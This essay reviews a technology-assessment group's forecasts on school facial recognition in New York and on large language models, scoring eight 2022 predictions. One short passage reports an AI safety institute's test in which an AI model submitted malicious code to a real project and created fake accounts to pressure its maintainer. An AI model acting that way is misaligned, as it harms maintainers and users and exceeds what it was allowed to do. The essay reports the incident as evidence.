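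Coyle, who works for the NYCLU, and Richardson trace the opposition to February 2018, when the local newspaper mentioned the plan. Jim Shultz, a parent, wrote a column against it and started a petition that more than a hundred residents signed. The school board approved the installation contract anyway. The system went live in January 2020 and, according to Foss, had 300 cameras.

State Assemblywoman Monica Wallace, from a neighboring district, introduced a moratorium bill in March 2019. Both chambers had passed it by July 22, 2020, before TAP published its report, so the report cannot have influenced their votes. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it that December.

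The law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, barred schools from using almost any biometric technology until July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorized it, whichever came later. The commissioner first had to wait for a review by the state's Office of Information Technology Services. The NYCLU says it found state officials approving grants for facial recognition despite the moratorium.

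The technology office issued its review in August 2023. Campus Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools* reports that the office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools may outweigh the benefits, but that administrative uses probably carry lower risks. The office also thought that safety concerns could justify using it on visitors. Others soon stated the conclusion about facial recognition without the "may". The Associated Press, in *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023), reported that the risks outweighed the benefits, and Wallace, in *Assemblymember Wallace*, said that they far outweighed them.

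Commissioner Betty Rosa went further than the review on September 27, 2023, when she ordered that no school in the state buy or use facial recognition unless a commissioner issues a new order. Her department had approved Lockport's system a few years earlier. In the order (New York State Education Department, 2023), Rosa cited possibly higher rates of false positives for people of color, women, children and other groups. She also objected that schools could use the technology without parents' consent, and found little information about real cases in which it had helped prevent violence.

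The commissioner imposed the ban. STPP wrongly states on its project page, *Facial Recognition in Schools*, that the legislature imposed it in response to the review. The legislature had passed the earlier moratorium and left the later decision to the commissioner. Wallace, who wrote the moratorium bill, credits Rosa with the ban.

The evidence that TAP influenced the review comes from the same page. According to STPP, the technology office cited the 2020 report and its finding that facial recognition would normalize surveillance, as CCTV had in Britain. Rosa did not give that finding as a reason for her order. She also let districts decide whether to use fingerprinting, because she saw little cause for concern.

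TAP had treated school fingerprinting as a warning. Galligan and colleagues argued that paying for lunch with a fingerprint teaches children to give away biometric data without thinking about it. If Rosa had accepted that argument, she would have had reason to restrict fingerprint scanners too. She reached TAP's main recommendation largely for other reasons, namely errors, consent and the lack of proven benefits.

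A future commissioner could lift the ban without asking the legislature. In March 2026, four state senators introduced *An Act to amend the state technology law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would take away that power and permanently ban most biometric technology in schools. The bill would still let students use fingerprints to log in to their devices.

### The case for the cameras

Vendors mostly defend a narrower use of facial recognition than the one TAP feared. Parker told Foss that schools want to screen visitors, not monitor students. The Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) argues that New York is denying schools "potentially life-saving" security tools.

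A 2023 article in Campus Security Today cites a state survey in which 22 percent of New York districts planned to use facial recognition and another 54 percent were open to it. The article concludes that most districts see the technology's value, but the districts that were only open to it had not yet decided that it was a good idea.

A system that searched only for barred visitors would avoid many of the harms that TAP predicted. Galligan and colleagues would require less accuracy for identifying visitors than for policing students. But cameras at a school entrance scan everyone who comes in, and unless a law forbids adding students to the database, only district policy keeps them out.

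It is hard to prove or disprove that the cameras make schools safer. School shootings are so rare, Galligan and colleagues point out, that even a long study of many schools might not show whether the cameras had prevented any. False alarms are easier to observe. The NYCLU reports that security systems have repeatedly mistaken custodians' brooms for long guns, although these are errors in recognizing objects, not faces.

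New York can no longer provide much evidence about mission creep, because Lockport stopped using its system the same year it started. By early 2020, Sweden had already fined a municipality for using facial recognition to track high school attendance, and a French court had ruled against its use at the entrances of two high schools.

Michigan may be a better place to look, since some schools there now have facial recognition, according to a Michigan Public headline listed on STPP's project page. Records of whom staff searched for, and why, would show whether those schools have used the technology only for its original purpose.

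## Large language models: the 2022 predictions and how they have fared

Okerlund and colleagues published *What's in the Chatterbox?* in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their leading example was GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that outside developers could pay to use. In a test, people who tried to tell its news articles from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The team thought most of the public knew nothing about such systems, and no law anywhere dealt with them specifically.

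Three of the report's six implications concern what it takes to build the models, and three concern what happens when people use them.

### Building the models

Language models run in data centers, which need land, power and water. Okerlund and colleagues compared data centers to the highways that American planners built through Black and immigrant neighborhoods, which displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s. The team expected data centers to push out poor residents too, and to leave the remaining neighbors with pollution and higher bills. The analogy is weak on displacement because the highway planners wanted to clear those neighborhoods, whereas data center companies, as the team noted, were increasingly looking at cheap rural land.

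The report's best-known number, the 360,000 gallons of water a medium-sized data center uses each day, also needs care. It is less than 3 percent of what the city of Ann Arbor uses. The Ford School's press release for the report, *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022), gives the figure as if it applied to language models in general.

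The second implication is a growing demand for data. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave DNA to university researchers for a diabetes study. Other scientists then used it to investigate the tribe's origins and possible genetic links to mental illness, and the tribe sued and won a settlement. The team expected that people who learned their writing had trained a language model would feel similarly misused and share less about themselves online. It also argued that individual consent is not enough when one person's text can reveal things about relatives or neighbors.

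For the third, the normalizing of language models, the team looked at early cars. Many farmers at first hated the "devil wagon", which scared their livestock, but some then found that its engine could also shell corn and shear sheep. Manufacturers changed their designs and advertising to suit these uses. Okerlund and colleagues expected AI developers to win people over in the same way, by presenting the models as flexible and empowering. They also expected developers to seek customers among trusted institutions and to blame users when things went wrong.

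### Using the models

Genetic counselors were the team's main analog for skilled work. When companies began selling genetic tests directly to consumers, counselors kept the complicated, urgent and stressful cases. The team expected language models to take over routine tasks in many professions and leave people with the harder ones.

The team based its prediction of social fragmentation on several histories, including that of American television news. For decades Americans watched the evening news on one of three networks, until cable channels began to cater to different political audiences. The team expected language models to divide people further by tailoring information to each user.

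Okerlund and colleagues also predicted that the models would, in the long run, make people generally suspicious about who wrote what. Their analog was Turnitin, software that checks student papers for plagiarism. Essay-writing services and websites soon offered ways around it, and the team expected the same contest between detection and evasion over AI-written text.

The argument for the remaining implication, that language models will reinforce inequality, relies heavily on an analogy to the spirometer, a device that measures how much air a patient breathes in and out. Its software uses a lower standard of "normal" for Black patients, so a Black patient has to be sicker than a white patient before the machine reports a problem. The practice goes back to slavery, when white slaveholders found lower lung function in enslaved people and ignored the effects of forced labor and abuse. In 1999,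 an insulation manufacturer facing asbestos claims used the difference to demand that its Black employees show more severe disease before they could get compensation.

The team then imagined an app that summarizes medical research and recommends treatment. If the research contains the same false assumption, the app will repeat it, and doctors may trust the advice because it looks objective.

The analogy identifies a real mechanism, but a racial assumption is harder to remove from a language model than from a spirometer, which applies an explicit rule that an engineer can find and delete. A language model has no single line of code to correct. However, it also learns from the many papers that criticize the spirometer, which could make it less likely to repeat the assumption. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots about race-based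 medical beliefs, including one about lung capacity, and all four sometimes gave race-based answers. That supports the prediction for the models of 2023, which are now long out of date.

### Science and the recommendations

In the report's separate section on scientific research, the team expected academic publishers to train models on the journals they own and use those models to strengthen their hold on universities. It also expected more studies that find correlations in large datasets without explaining them, fewer citations, and a stronger position for English. The team thought any models used for peer review would favor conventional work.

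The 2022 report's main recommendation was that the US government regulate language models, for example through the Federal Trade Commission. Regulators would evaluate and approve models, test them periodically, run a public complaint system and require labels on AI-written text. Apps would face more scrutiny where the stakes were higher, as in medicine or criminal justice. Environmental reviews of new data centers would have to consider local utility prices.

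The team also called for job retraining, a guaranteed basic income and universal health care. These are very large remedies, given that the team expected the technology to change most jobs rather than eliminate them.

### Scoring eight predictions

The quotations below come from the report, which abbreviates large language models as "LLMs".

| Prediction in 2022 | Main basis | Score in December 2026 |
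|---|---|---|
| Data centers will bring "higher utility prices", and the law will treat protests "as criminal offenses" | Pipelines, mines and existing data centers | Partly borne out |
| Developers will seek a place in systems "governed by trusted institutions" | Facial recognition, pulse oximeters | Borne out |
| Teachers will try to detect AI-written papers, and "students will fight to stay one step ahead" | Turnitin | Borne out |
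| LLMs "will transform, rather than replace, most occupations" | Genetic counselors, self-checkout, traffic lights | Partly borne out |
| Scientists' translations "will likely be filled with errors and this practice will stop" | The languages in the training data | Wrong for widely written languages, undecided for others |
| "Only a handful of large tech companies can afford to develop them" | Existing writing on AI | Partly borne out |
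| "Scientists will come to distrust LLMs" | Patent examiners, ethics boards | Undecided |
| LLMs "replicate the past" and will probably fail "to identify truly novel work" | The age of the training data | Wrong on producing new work, undecided on recognizing it |

Local conflict over data centers has become a national political issue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills blamed on data centers. This doesn't prove that data centers raised the bills, but the team correctly predicted the grievance. Residents near data centers in Oregon and Washington State were already complaining in 2022, which made the prediction easier.

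The legal prediction is harder to score. Okerlund and colleagues expected the US government to classify data centers as "critical infrastructure", but federal policy already counted information technology as a critical sector. A better test is whether states prosecute peaceful protesters. In 2018, officers in Louisiana arrested three people who were observing pipeline construction from a canoe and a kayak, though prosecutors later dropped the charges. It is not yet clear whether opponents of data centers will face similar treatment.

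**Trusted institutions.** Massachusetts has introduced a ChatGPT assistant for a state workforce of nearly 40,000, according to Mass Insider's *Massachusetts Launches Enterprise AI Assistant Across State Government* (2026). The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* assures workers that their prompts will not train public models, so the state evidently expected the data worries the team had described.

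This was a fairly safe prediction, because most software companies would like a state government as a customer. The team's more important claim was that agencies would use language models to decide who gets help, and that the decisions would be biased. Michigan now uses AI to help review cases in SNAP, the federal food aid program. But Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes the state as saying that it does not process cases with public-facing generative AI. That does not establish what kind of AI the state does use, so the case cannot settle the claim.

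**Detecting AI-written text.** Turnitin itself added an AI-writing detector in 2023, and other companies sell tools that rewrite text to get past detectors. This is the report's clearest success, helped by an analog very similar to what the report predicted.

**Work.** The best evidence for the team's predictions comes from science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 percent who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking, which is much like what happened to genetic counselors.

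Scientists are a small and secure group, however, and their experience is weak evidence about translators or call center workers. In a Gallup survey, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), only 16 percent of US employees said they used AI daily. It is too early to say what will happen to "most occupations". In the University of Michigan's one-page summary of the report (2022), the phrase is "many occupations", which is a much easier prediction to get right.

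The team also expected unions to be the first to resist. *Artificial Intelligence in State Government* (2025), a report from AFT, a union that represents teachers and public employees, offers advice on "navigating" AI adoption and protecting workers. This is early union activity, but it falls short of the strikes against self-checkout that the team studied.

**Translation.** Okerlund and colleagues doubted that the models would translate well even between English and Chinese, and they expected worse results for other languages. Kocmi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that a general-purpose language model was at or near the top for most of the language pairs in the field's main annual contest in 2024. But most of those languages have plenty of written text, and the contest did not test the Indigenous languages and dialects that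 concerned Okerlund's team most.

**Control by a few firms.** In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three. So a few companies do lead the field, although the 2022 report did not list Anthropic among the major developers.

The field is more open below the top. Amazon, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms release models that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Cheap access weakens the leaders' control over who can use a capable model, but it has less effect on who can build the best ones. The makers of the downloadable models are also mostly large or well-funded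 companies.

**Scientists' trust.** Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey used AI every day. This counts against the prediction but does not refute it, because people can use a tool they distrust.

In 1836, Congress required the Patent Office to hire examiners with scientific training. They found that few applications deserved a patent, and patent lawyers protested until the office lowered its standards. The team inferred from this analog that professions resist outside evaluators. The prediction may have gone wrong because most scientists met language models as assistants that they chose to use. It could still hold for journals that impose AI reviewers.

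Okerlund and colleagues wrote that the models "replicate the past" to warn app developers about outdated language. But they also called it "coincidental" when a model knew something about the world, and told developers not to treat models as a source of intelligence. That view has held up poorly. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed it, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have read and understood the proof. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved with the help of AI the same month.

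Software can check whether a proof is correct, but an editor also needs to know whether the result is original or important. A fair test of the prediction about peer review would be to give a model old submissions, including some that reviewers wrongly rejected, and see whether it identified the ones that later turned out to be important.

### Which predictions needed the analogs?

Many of the report's concerns were already familiar in 2021. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, had warned about energy use, biased training data, and datasets so large that nobody knew what was in them. Other writers had covered propaganda, leaks of personal data and the dominance of large companies. Okerlund and colleagues cite this earlier work, and the case-study method deserves no extra credit for concerns they share with it.

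The analogs added most to the predictions about how people and institutions would react. *Stochastic Parrots* led the team to expect pressure on energy systems, and the histories of pipelines and mines led it to expect fights over where to build. The analogs also gave the team reason to doubt the common forecast of mass job losses.

The team's clearest mistakes, on translation and new work, came mainly from assuming that a model could not do much better than its training data seemed to allow. The analogs therefore scored better than the technical reasoning. But eight predictions are a small sample, and "companies will seek government customers" is easier to get right than a forecast of what a new machine can do.

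### What the report missed

The report does not cover language models acting as autonomous agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Okerlund and colleagues describe systems that take in text and return text. They noticed that GPT-3 could write computer code but treated this as one more writing task, even though code also lets a model operate other software.

AI agents have since created problems that the six implications do not cover. In a July 2026 test, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

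Okerlund and colleagues used Boeing's 737 MAX as an analog to show how a company shifts blame. The plane had software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes. The team could also have used the case to ask what happens when software acts on its own and the people in charge do not understand it well enough to stop it.

Okerlund and colleagues had little reason to ask whether language models would act independently, because nobody they were reading described the models that way. An analog can show what might follow if a machine acts independently, but not that a text generator will become such a machine. Bowman (2023) argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that many important abilities emerge unpredictably as companies spend more on the models. Okerlund and colleagues had warned that some future uses would be "difficult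 or impossible to predict".

They also expected most people to use language models through specialized apps, and they urged developers to design models for specific purposes. Instead, hundreds of millions of people used a general-purpose chatbot directly.

### TAP's claims of accuracy and influence

In a July 2024 abstract, Parthasarathy said that TAP had accurately predicted many of the impacts of the technologies it had studied. Of the eight predictions about language models above, two have clearly come true and three have partly come true, so "many" is defensible if partial successes count. But she also said that there "still is" very little analysis or evidence of the models' social impacts. If so, it was too early in 2024 to know how accurate the predictions about them were.

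She also said that TAP had shaped the debate over language models, including research, advocacy and policy agendas, but the abstract gives no examples. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the participants in a Senate subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. TAP may have influenced others, such as advocates or state officials, but Congress has not set up the federal approval system that the report put first.

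### Kleinman's own statements

Kleinman has made few public statements about generative AI that are easy to trace. The 2022 press release quotes Parthasarathy and Okerlund but not her. Her two clearest statements are about AI in government.

In her keynote on July 16, 2025, she presented STPP's AI handbook for local governments, which helps officials weigh the risks before deciding whether to use AI. According to STPP, she said that some uses had succeeded but the potential for unintended harm was significant. She argued that when AI goes wrong, the fault often lies in "the choice to use a technology at all rather than humans". She was speaking about AI in general, not only about language models.

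Her comments in May 2026 were more specific. The Ford School's *State governments are experimenting with AI introduction* (2026) quotes her as saying that, without a clear policy, "people are trying stuff". Route Fifty's *Artificial intelligence creates a brave new world for state agencies in Michigan* (2026) carries the same remarks. Kleinman said generative AI is hard for governments to regulate partly because any employee can open a free ChatGPT account or pay for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.
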